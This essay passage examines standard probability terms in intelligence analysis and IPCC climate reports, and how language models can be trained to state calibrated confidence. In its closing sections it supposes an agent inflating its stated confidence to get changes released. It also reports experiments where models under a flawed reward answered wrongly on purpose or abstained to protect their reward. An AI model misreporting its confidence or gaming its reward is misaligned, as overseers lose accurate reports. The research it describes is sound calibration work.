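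An analyst can also use an official term but mean a different probability by it. For *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each of eight phrases. They used the average answers to build a new scale, which assigned each probability to the phrase that fitted it best. They then tested the new scale and the official ones on 27 British analysts.

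The British analysts' readings fell inside the American ranges 53% of the time, inside the ranges of an older British scale 56% of the time, and inside those of the new scale 79% of the time. For most phrases, their readings were closer to the American scale than to their own country's.

The 79% is less impressive than it looks, because a scale can capture more readings by using wider bands. The official American band for the lowest term runs from 1% to 5%, while the British analysts' best number for "remote chance" averaged 17%. A few very high answers probably pulled that average up, since the standard deviation was 31 points. Extending the band to 15% would match more people's intuitions, but analysts would then have to use the same term for a 1% risk of war and a 15% risk.

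### Whether readers recover the ranges

Policymakers get no training in the scale, so it helps them only if they look it up or already read the words as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Verbal probabilities* with 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

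One group saw only the words. The others could click a link to the official table, hover over the term to see its range, or read the range in brackets after the term.

Wintle and colleagues measured the overlap between each reader's range and the official one:

overlap = width of the part that both ranges share / width from the lowest to the highest limit of either.

The official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If a reader takes the term to mean 1–15%, the two ranges overlap on 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, or 53%.

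Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure gives readers lower scores for being more precise. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–75% is entirely within the official range of 55–80%, yet scores only 60%. They reanalysed the same data using the share of the reader's range that lies inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%.

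| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, revised measure | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Everyone scores better on the revised measure, but the order is almost unchanged, and putting the range in the sentence helps most on either measure. The link did little because readers seldom used it. Only 47% clicked it at all, and those who did opened the table for about two of the eight sentences. A busy official is unlikely to open it more often, since these readers had nothing else to do.

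Even when the range was printed beside the word, nearly a fifth of readers' best guesses fell outside it. Readers also did worse with "unlikely" than with "likely". But the participants weren't policymakers, who see the same terms every week and might learn what they mean.

Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, so even a reader who knows the scale perfectly can't tell where in that range an estimate falls. The payment agent that was only 60% sure could still have written "likely" and complied with the directive, even though the shop's threshold for releasing a change is 75%. A standard makes it possible to check over many uses whether a word matches its range, but a writer can still choose words strategically within each range and at its edges.

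### Whether the forecasts come true as often as they should

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government unit had made over about six years and found them very well calibrated. According to an account in Policy Options, events that analysts had given a 75% chance happened about 75% of the time. Analysts also generally gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, and senior analysts did this better than junior ones.

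The errors that did occur came mainly from underconfidence. Events that analysts called likely happened somewhat more often than their probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Policy Options reports that analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts than on easy ones, which surprised the researchers because people usually become overconfident when questions get hard.

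This is a mild kind of overhedging. It could be self-protection, since a forecast near 50% never looks badly wrong, or ordinary caution, and the calibration figures can't be used to tell which. Whatever the cause, managers who know that a unit's 70% forecasts come true 80% of the time can move the numbers away from 50% before passing them on. They could not do this with forecasts that have no number or agreed range.

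The two researchers' follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts. They could code 2,013 of them by translating words like "likely" into numbers. These forecasts were again very well calibrated but underconfident, and easy topics didn't explain the results. Key judgments, which policymakers are most likely to read, were as good as the rest. But the accuracy results leave out the other 44% of forecasts, which could include the vaguest.

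Neither study shows that a fixed vocabulary made the analysts accurate, because neither had a comparison group without one. The vocabulary did make their accuracy measurable. The results may not apply to American agencies, which are much larger and seem to link words to numbers more loosely.

### The trouble with "moderate confidence"

A confidence level rates how good the basis for a judgment is, separately from how likely the event is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 50% estimate for a coup that is based on thin and contradictory reports.

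Probability and confidence aren't fully independent. The National Intelligence University paper gives two invented forecasts. In the first, an analyst judges with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, which makes sense. In the second, the analyst judges with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade. The paper calls this nonsensical, and it is hard to see how weak evidence could justify near certainty.

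The 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence but never defined the term. The agencies settled on high, moderate and low, and agreed that the quality of sources mattered most. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception, so "moderate confidence" could mean different things at different agencies. Policymakers were confused too, especially when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence.

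In 2013 a senior official told analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately, and the 2015 directive made this a rule. According to the university's paper, the confusion continued. The agencies commissioned a study from a contractor, set up a working group and were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. Meanwhile, most reports appeared to default to "moderate" confidence.

If nearly every judgment gets the same confidence level, readers can't use that level to decide which judgments to doubt, just as they couldn't if a model gave 60% to every answer. "Moderate" is also the safest choice for an analyst, because no single event can show that "moderate confidence" was wrong, while a 90% forecast can count against its author if the event doesn't happen.

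The paper lists four options for its readers to vote on: better guidance, a more rigorous version of the levels, a replacement, or no change. It doesn't recommend one. Its information ends in April 2019, so it can't show whether later guidance or the annual training has helped.

Under Britain's newer, more demanding version, analysts rate the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complex or volatile the subject is, then explain in writing what uncertainty remains and why. PHIA adds that confidence can indicate how likely a judgment is to change. The ratings can therefore be tested by checking whether analysts revise low-confidence judgments more often than high-confidence ones, but PHIA's guidance reports no such test.

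### Why analysts avoid numbers

Many of these problems would be smaller if analysts wrote "60%" or "55% to 65%". British analysts don't because, according to PHIA's guidance, most judgments don't come from quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look more precise than it is.

People can forecast political events more finely than seven words allow, although this worry is reasonable for any single number. Researchers took 764,448 numerical forecasts about international affairs, rounded them to coarser levels and compared the accuracy before and after. Rounding consistently lost information, and the loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or particular kinds of question. More skilled, experienced and trained forecasters tended to lose the most from rounding. Mathematical ability and education mattered less.

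We can estimate the loss with the squared-error score from earlier. If an analyst believes p but the reader understands q, the extra loss is (q − p)² on average. If beliefs are spread evenly over a band of width w and the reader always takes its midpoint, the average extra loss in that band is w²/12. For "likely", that is 0.25²/12, or about 0.005. The unavoidable loss for a 67.5% forecast is about 0.22, so using the word instead of a number adds only about 2%.

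The average loss is small, but it falls mostly on decisions near a threshold, where the right action differs between 60% and 78%. Actual readers also don't choose the midpoint that reliably.

The forecasts in the rounding study were numerical from the start and had clear outcomes. An analyst's question may be vaguer, such as whether a government will "lose control", and Wallsten and Budescu argued that a precise number would then be misleading. Giving a numerical range mostly solves this problem. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* found that people's preference for words in some situations became much weaker once words and numbers were equally precise. Much of the appeal of words may therefore be their vagueness, which a range can also express.

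Analysts seem to get used to numbers. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes, who co-wrote the calibration study, had his Canadian unit add figures out of ten to its reports, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, his analysts resisted at first because the figures might look like scientific measurements. Barnes reported that they got used to the figures and paid more attention to their judgments. He was describing his own reform, but the practice did last eight years.

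Some analysts also prefer words because they fear blame, and a word leaves them room to argue about what they meant. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments on how audiences judge forecasters. Forecasters who gave an event a low probability kept more credibility with a number if the event happened, but with a word if it didn't. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

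So using numbers helped forecasters' credibility in the case that analysts probably fear most, when a disaster they had called unlikely happens. It reduced their credibility somewhat when the forecast turned out well, which presumably worries analysts less. But these were experiments, and a congressional inquiry may judge analysts more harshly.

Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, American military staff put the plan's chances at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said they had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. Gray came to think the wording had helped cause the disaster. The vague wording didn't protect the planners either, as Kennedy resented his advisers for not making their doubts clearer.

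The last common objection is that leaders don't want numbers. Kennedy's reaction counts against this, as does the planning chairman's request to Kent for the odds in 1951. Research on medical risk also shows that readers in general tend to prefer numbers. But two anecdotes and research on patients aren't enough to establish what most presidents want.

Busy leaders may well prefer words to numbers in one respect, because words can hint at what to do. In the second of Collins and Mandel's experiments, words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and numbers did the reverse. But Directive 203 forbids analysts from shaping their judgments to favour a policy, and an analyst who can choose between "some chance of success" and "success is doubtful" can imply a recommendation without admitting it.

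Analysts also prefer words to numbers for the same innocent reasons most people do. Dhami (2018) notes that people prefer words especially strongly when their uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as it does in most intelligence work.

### Fewer bands or more numbers

The former analyst in The Cipher Brief wants to replace the seven bands with four, arguing that analysts can't distinguish probabilities to within five points, waste time debating whether something is likely or very likely, and would use a simpler scale more often.

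The directive requires less than the complaint about five points suggests, since "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points. Fewer bands would also lose more information. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and readers take midpoints, the seven American bands add about 0.0033 to the average squared error, and four equal bands would add 0.0052. Both are small compared with the unavoidable error of 0.167, so a four-band scale could still be more accurate in practice if analysts followed it and ignored the seven-band one. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would follow it.

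Mandel and Tetlock's (2018) main objection in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* is that respected insiders set the profession's norms without testing whether they work. They also argue that some current practices may make analysis worse. Judging whether a report meets the American standards is difficult too. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a study by Marcoci and colleagues in which single raters were unreliable and dependable ratings required groups of three or more.

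Other reformers want analysts to use more numbers. *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* (Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) recommends exploring numerical probabilities wherever feasible. Ho and colleagues suggest keeping the words and adding a numerical range, as in "very likely, between 90% and 95%". The range can be narrower than the official band when the analyst knows more.

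Putting a narrow numerical range beside the term seems the better option. In Wintle's experiment, ranges in the text helped readers far more than any other format, and a narrower range would also limit an analyst's freedom to choose a flattering word. Directive 203 requires its standard terms but doesn't forbid a number beside them, so an American analyst could write "likely (60% to 65%)" under the current rules. British guidance uses terms in place of numerical probabilities, so PHIA would have to change it before British analysts could do the same.

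## Standard likelihood and confidence terms in climate assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, has had a vocabulary like Kent's since 2000. In the panel's first two assessments, each chapter team described uncertainty in its own way. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider then wrote guidance for the third assessment that tied five confidence levels to numbers. "High confidence" meant a chance of 67% to 95%. They expected that such guidelines would never be final, and the IPCC has since revised them twice.

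Three working groups write each assessment. Working Group I covers the physical climate, Working Group II the effects of climate change, and Working Group III ways to reduce emissions. Governments approve each group's summary for policymakers line by line. Far more people read the summaries than the chapters, so the standard terms matter most there.

### Ranges inside ranges

The current scale comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The IPCC kept the scale for its sixth assessment, completed in 2023, for consistency between the two reports.

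| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Extra terms that authors may use where appropriate.

Most of these ranges are nested. "Likely" means at least 66%, so a finding with a 92% chance of being right is both "likely" and "very likely". On the American intelligence scale, which has separate bands, it is only "very likely". Working Group I also used separate bands in the IPCC's third assessment, where "likely" meant 66% to 90%, but guidance from the IPCC (2005) removed the upper limit.

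With nested ranges, a track record can show that authors were overconfident but not that they were too cautious. Suppose authors call 100 findings "likely" and 95 of them turn out to be right. On the American scale, they were too cautious, since "likely" stops at 80%. On the IPCC scale, they used the word correctly. An author who is afraid of being wrong can therefore always pick a weaker term, even though Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the language that conveys the most information.

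Authors can have a good reason to leave out the upper limit, though. A climate model may give an outcome a 95% chance while the scientists who use it suspect that it omits something important. They may be sure that the real chance is above two thirds without knowing how far above, and "at least 66%" is an imprecise but clear way to say so. But readers can't tell this caution from the self-protective kind, and anyone who assumes that authors always pick the strongest term they can will take "likely" to mean 66% to 90%.

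The extra terms also overlap in the middle of the scale. *Climate change assessments* (2010), the InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC's procedures, points out that an outcome with a 55% chance is both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not". Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, authors who know enough should preferably give a range such as 90–95% without a term. They should also not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is, a case for which Kent had reserved "possible".

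### Building a confidence level

For findings without a probability, IPCC authors can use one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". The level depends on how they rate the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high). Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results. American intelligence agencies never quite settled what their own confidence levels should depend on.

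| Evidence and agreement | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level or a likelihood |
| Only one of the two | A confidence level or a likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | The two ratings only |

Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but the guidance lets authors decide exactly how to convert them into a rating. They must also include in the chapter a "traceable account" of how they reached that rating.

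Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. This would have revealed the disagreement on Kent's board before the report went out. They also suggest stating both sides of a risk, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, so that a writer can't stress whichever side suits them.

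The relationship between confidence and likelihood is less clear. Authors should generally use a likelihood term only when their confidence is high or very high, and in that case they needn't state it. Some authors therefore treat "very likely" as their own judgment about the world, but most seem to treat it as the result of a particular model or analysis, which they still have to judge.

The likelihood term can depend on whether it describes a model's result or the authors' own judgment. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 95% chance. The authors are 80% sure that the model is sound, and if it isn't, they would put the chance at 50%. Their own estimate is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, so they would call the outcome "likely", although the model's result alone would make it "very likely".

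### Confident statements that nobody could refute

In the fourth assessment, published in 2007, confidence levels still had numbers. "Very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, and "high confidence" about 8 in 10. Working Group II relied mainly on this scale, Working Group I preferred likelihood terms, and Working Group III used only ratings of evidence and agreement.

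The InterAcademy Council found that Working Group II had often attached its confidence levels to sentences with no definite meaning. One finding, with very high confidence, was that nearly all European regions would be "negatively affected by some future impacts of climate change". It is hard to imagine what could show this to be wrong. Another finding, with high confidence, was that summer rainfall in Central and Eastern Europe would decrease, health risks from heatwaves would increase and forests would become less productive. It included no dates and no assumed level of warming. Many of the 71 conclusions in the summary's section on future impacts had the same gaps.

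A third example is less precise than its number, date and high confidence rating suggest. The summary warned that in some African countries, yields from rain-fed farming "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". "Up to 50%" includes a fall of 1%, and "could" allows for no fall at all. The council remarked that the words "up to" arguably made the statement certain to be true. The claim also rested on only a small number of unpublished studies.

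The council warned that authors who use the confidence scale this way will probably word conclusions "so vaguely as to make them impossible to refute". High confidence in such a conclusion is easy to justify but conveys very little information. The payment agent could write, "We have very high confidence that there may be some issues in certain cases", and comply with any published likelihood or confidence scale, because standardizing the probability term doesn't make the claim checkable.

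The summary condenses a long report, so some of the missing details may have been in the chapters. But policymakers mostly read the summary, where confidence levels made empty sentences look like findings.

The assessment's best-known error was of the opposite kind. Working Group II wrote that if warming continued at its current rate, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, and perhaps sooner, was "very high", a term that isn't on the likelihood scale. Two comments from expert reviewers had pointed to problems with the passage, but the authors and review editors didn't deal with them. Critics could attack the claim because it named a date. Hardly anyone would have noticed if the report had said, with very high confidence, that glaciers would face serious challenges in future. An author who watched the scandal could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to give dates.

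### What the IPCC changed

Mastrandrea and colleagues responded to the council's main points on uncertainty. They removed the numbers from the confidence scale and told authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". All three working groups now had to assess evidence and agreement and give a traceable account of how they did so. They also said that findings should be general enough to fit the evidence, but not so general that they lose their meaning.

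Removing the numbers addressed the council's complaint that authors were giving probabilities to vague statements, but it also removed a way to check the authors. Under the 2007 scale, someone could in principle have collected the definite claims made with high confidence and counted whether about eight in ten came true. That check has not been possible since 2010, because "high confidence" no longer corresponds to a specific success rate.

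The warning about overly general findings is sensible, but it includes no test for when a finding is too general. British intelligence standards require a hypothesis, a probability term and a time frame, and an editor can easily check whether a sentence has all three. If an editor thinks a climate finding has lost its meaning, they have to argue the point with its authors.

### How authors have used the scheme

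IPCC authors have adopted the terms. Summaries in the fourth assessment contained an average of 4.3 standard terms per page, while two special reports from 2019, one on land and the other on oceans and ice, contained about 11.

However, IPCC reports mostly use the confidence scale, which cannot be scored. Confidence levels made up 79% of the standard terms in the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, 94% in the land report's summary and 98.5% in the oceans report's summary. This is partly because Working Group I has models that produce probabilities, while researchers who study social effects often have nothing comparable. In the 1.5°C report, 71% of the likelihood terms in the chapters came from a single chapter, which had 42% of the report's authors with Working Group I experience.

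Terms that express low certainty are fairly common in the chapters of the special reports but rare in the summaries for policymakers. People who wrote the 2019 reports explained in interviews that space was short, and that governments would ask why they were being told about findings held with little confidence. Leaving out such findings is reasonable in a short summary, but a reader who sees almost nothing below medium confidence may underestimate how much remains unknown.

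The 14 people interviewed, two of whom sat on the IPCC's governing bureau, generally liked the scheme but disagreed about how it worked. Most treated confidence as following directly from the ratings of evidence and agreement, but two thought it added something. One of them thought that rating the evidence only describes the literature, so the author can't be blamed if the finding turns out wrong, while stating a confidence level means taking responsibility for the finding. An author who thinks this way could give only the ratings to avoid blame.

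Others said they ran out of time. Most IPCC authors do this work on top of their normal jobs, and some teams added the uncertainty terms at the end. The preprint *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* objects that confidence levels often come from expert judgment rather than a repeatable process, and proposes basing them on systematic reviews of the evidence where these exist.

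A fixed vocabulary can even produce new vagueness. One author often wanted to summarize the evidence as "likely" or "unlikely" but had no probability to support either word. The author still needed a way to summarize the evidence, and followed the rules by writing "it is expected that" or "evidence is unconvincing that" instead. These phrases have no official meaning, so they are harder for readers to check.

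### What readers make of the terms

David Budescu, one of the psychologists who used spinners to measure how people interpret probability words, has led the main experiments on how the public reads IPCC reports. The first, described in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), had 223 participants from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report, with terms such as "very likely", and gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

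One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the official table at any time. A third saw the official numerical range with each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one. The results below pool the two groups without numbers in the text, and separately pool the two groups with them.

| Term | Official range in 2007 | Median best estimate, without → with numbers | Typical width of a reader's range, without → with numbers |
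|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% → 90% | 26 → 16 points |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% → 70% | 30 → 23 points |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% → 24% | 29 → 21 points |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% → 17% | 23 → 16 points |

When the terms appeared without numbers, participants interpreted them as probabilities closer to 50% than the authors intended. This was especially true of "very unlikely", to which the typical reader gave a probability no lower than to "unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

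The figures for the negative terms may be too high. To get enough examples, Budescu and colleagues reworded four sentences, and three became double negatives. One said it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed the "not" might have answered 90%, and since each person's figure is an average over three sentences, one such slip would raise it a lot. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, which suggests that such slips aren't the main explanation for the high figures.

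Access to the official table helped a little. Excluding "more likely than not", 6% of the ranges people gave fell entirely within the official range when they saw only the words, compared with 13.5% when they could open the table. Including numbers in the text reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Ranges in brackets helped more in Wintle and colleagues' experiment with American intelligence reports.

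Printing the official ranges moved readers' interpretations towards the right part of the scale, but only narrower ranges made them much more precise. For "likely", people gave ranges 30 points wide without any numbers, 32 points wide when they saw the official range, which runs up to 100%, and 19 points wide when they saw a 10-point range. For "very likely", the widths were 26 points without numbers, 23 with the official range and 11 with a 5-point range.

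Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend ranges that fit each finding, such as "likely (66%–85%)" for one and "likely (80%–90%)" for another. This would also remove most of the ambiguity in a nested scale. They want authors to define events more precisely too, since people may disagree about what counts as a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents even if they agree on what "very unlikely" means.

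In the first experiment, people's attitudes to climate change had no consistent effect on how they read the terms. In a follow-up with a broader group of Americans, which Budescu, Por and Broomell published in 2012, the readings did vary with people's politics and their beliefs about climate change. Adding numbers helped regardless of those views, which matters because many of the IPCC's readers already have strong opinions.

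*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest experiment, which had 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. One group read the IPCC's sentences with its table of terms and their numerical ranges, and the other always saw the range beside the term. In every sample, according to Budescu's 2016 summary for an IPCC meeting, people's readings were much closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended. Printing the ranges beside the terms brought readings nearer to the official meanings and helped people distinguish one term from another. The pattern was similar across languages, so it can't be specific to English words like "likely".

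Some shift towards the middle is almost unavoidable in readers' average estimates. A reader who is unsure about a term that means 90% to 100% can guess at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so careless or confused answers lower the average. This can't fully explain the shift, since the median for "very likely" was also below 90% in the first experiment. The cause hardly matters to an overseer, because if authors write "very likely" and readers act as if they had written "probably", the warning is weaker than intended.

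### Numbers beside the words

Printing the probability range beside each term is an easy but partial remedy. The InterAcademy Council recommended it in 2010, citing the Illinois experiment. The guidance that followed allows authors to give a range instead of a term but doesn't require both, and the sixth assessment still explained its terms in a footnote. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on the 2014 results for the news site SciDev.Net. In their article, Budescu warned that conservative readings of the terms could dilute the IPCC's message, but two Indian IPCC authors disagreed with each other about the proposal to add ranges.

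Printing numbers beside the standard terms would make the text harder to read, particularly on pages with ten or more terms. But most of those terms are now confidence levels, which have no numbers attached. Printing the numbers would therefore add few figures to a typical recent summary, and it would leave most of the summary's judgments no clearer.

The next chance to change the scheme is the seventh assessment. As of December 2026, the IPCC doesn't appear to have published new guidance on uncertainty for it, which would leave the 2010 version in place. Experts reviewed Working Group I's first draft between August and October (IPCC, 2026), and the authors met in Tanzania in November to go through the comments (Davies, *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*, 2026). Governments have yet to agree when the reports will come out (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*,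 2026). A new definition of "high confidence" would come late for authors who have already drafted their chapters, but the reports could still print "66–100%" after the word "likely".

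## Training a model to use a fixed scale

Climate authors and intelligence analysts have used "likely" loosely all their lives before they adopt a likelihood scale. A language model learns the same habit from human writing, but its developer can retrain it and test the result on thousands of questions. The cheapest option requires no training.

### The table in the prompt

The shop could paste the American intelligence scale into the agent's instructions and tell it to use only those terms. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* uses prompts of this kind, which limit a model to one term from a list. Some add a second list for how uncertain the event is, so the model must choose a term from each, much as intelligence analysts do with likelihood and confidence.

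A table defines "likely" for the model. Models need the definition because they assign higher numbers to most probability words than people do, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that neither a larger model nor a request for explanations reliably fixed this. The agent still has to work out whether the chance that refunds will fail is 10% or 40%.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, tested whether models can apply the IPCC's official confidence scale from a prompt. They collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each with its authors' confidence level, then hid the levels in 300 and asked models to supply them. GPT-4 picked the right level out of four 44.3% of the time, and 47.0% after seeing one example of each level. Three college-educated people with no climate expertise managed about 36%, and guessing would give 25%. All three models in the study overestimated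 the confidence level of low- and medium-confidence sentences.

Two years later, the score had barely changed, even with better models. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) measured a score of 48.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they let the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, it became more overconfident, and beyond a modest amount of reasoning its accuracy also fell.

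Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3% with web search. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than long reasoning. They may be right, but the IPCC's reports are online with the confidence level printed after each sentence, so the model could have just looked up the answers.

A model with only 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on the other 7,794 sentences, scored 53.7%, beating every far larger model that was only prompted and had no search. Newer models may well do better, and the task concerns other people's findings rather than the model's own answers. Still, the result suggests that a model learns a scale better from many examples than from a definition.

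### A number from the model, a word from the software

The agent could also state only a number and let a short program add the word. If the agent states 60%, the program looks up the range and prints "likely (60%)". The word then always fits the table, even if the agent's own use of "likely" would have shifted between tasks. The program can also apply one rule to chances on the border between two American bands, such as 80%. If a second model summarizes the report, the shop can send the number in a separate field that bypasses that model, so the number isn't lost in rewriting.

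Software can correct the agent's number. If claims the agent rated 90% likely have turned out to be true 75% of the time, the software can report 75% instead.

The instructions should specify what the number refers to. Jiang and colleagues point out that "I think there is an 80% chance" could mean either that the model feels 80% sure or that its answer has an 80% chance of being correct. The shop can check only the second claim against its log.

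With a fixed scale, the agent no longer chooses its own wording, but it still chooses the number. An agent rewarded for released changes can write 80% when its own estimate is 60%. Even honest numbers are unreliable, at least from models that haven't been trained to use the scale. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B to rate its confidence in trivia answers from 0 to 10. It mostly chose 8 or higher, but got 63% of the questions right.

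### Training the number

Training with a proper scoring rule encourages a model to state its honest probability, but using the rule as the only reward also encourages worthless answers. Under the squared-error rule, a model that is 60% sure of its answer and says so has an expected loss of 0.24. A model that writes nonsense and gives it a confidence of 0 loses nothing, because that confidence is perfectly accurate.

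Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a correct answer. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)².

A correct answer at 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. For a model whose answer has a chance p of being right,

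expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by setting q equal to p, which gives p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Deliberate nonsense still earns 0, but any honest attempt now earns at least that much on average.

The RLCR reward is closely related to the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues want in test instructions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive the reward from those thresholds. The derivation uses a series of quizzes, one for each threshold t from 0 to 1. By stating a single confidence q, a model enters its answer in every quiz with a threshold below q and abstains from the rest. If a quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a correct answer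 earns 1 − (1 − q)² in total and a wrong one loses q², which is exactly the RLCR reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions that each depend on two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason for doubt. They measured calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

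| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six unfamiliar tests | Calibration error on those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, this is nearly ideal, and accuracy barely fell. Telling the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

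The average error in the last column, 0.21, is less encouraging. It is the difference between 60% and 81%, which is enough to move a claim from "likely" to "very likely" and across the shop's 75% threshold for releasing a change. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent deliberate nonsense in another way. Their model writes its answer first, and training then adjusts only the confidence, so giving a bad answer on purpose can't raise the reward. The reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Training reduced calibration error on trivia from 0.35 to 0.02, with accuracy unchanged at 63%. Calibration error also fell sharply on medical exam questions the model hadn't trained on (0.45 to 0.11), but not on a test of common sense (0.28 to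 0.29).

A small mistake in the reward can again encourage nonsense answers. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the RLCR reward and with a version that doubles the squared penalty. Under the doubled version, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model that is less than 50% sure therefore gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence.

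| Questions with missing paragraphs | Correctness only | RLCR reward | Penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

The losses were proportionally largest on the hard questions, as the arithmetic predicts. Accuracy dropped to almost zero on one collection of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another. Tan and colleagues also found models that answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A reward designed to make models honest about uncertainty had led these models to protect their reward by not attempting an answer.

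None of these experiments trained a model on an official scale. A developer who wanted to do so might have the agent pick a word instead of a number, and score each word as the midpoint of its range. With squared error, this would shift the boundaries between words, because the agent does best with the word whose midpoint is nearest its belief. On the American scale, the midpoints are 50% for "roughly even chance" and 67.5% for "likely", so the agent should switch words at 58.75%, although "likely" officially starts at 55%. An agent that is 57% sure would score better with "roughly even chance", even though the correct word is "likely". It is safer to score the agent's number and have software convert it to a word.

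### Scoring the reader instead

RLCR needs a single answer that is right or wrong, but the agent's report on a code change may run to a page. For longer texts, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) test the reader instead of the writer. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, they define a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions from it.

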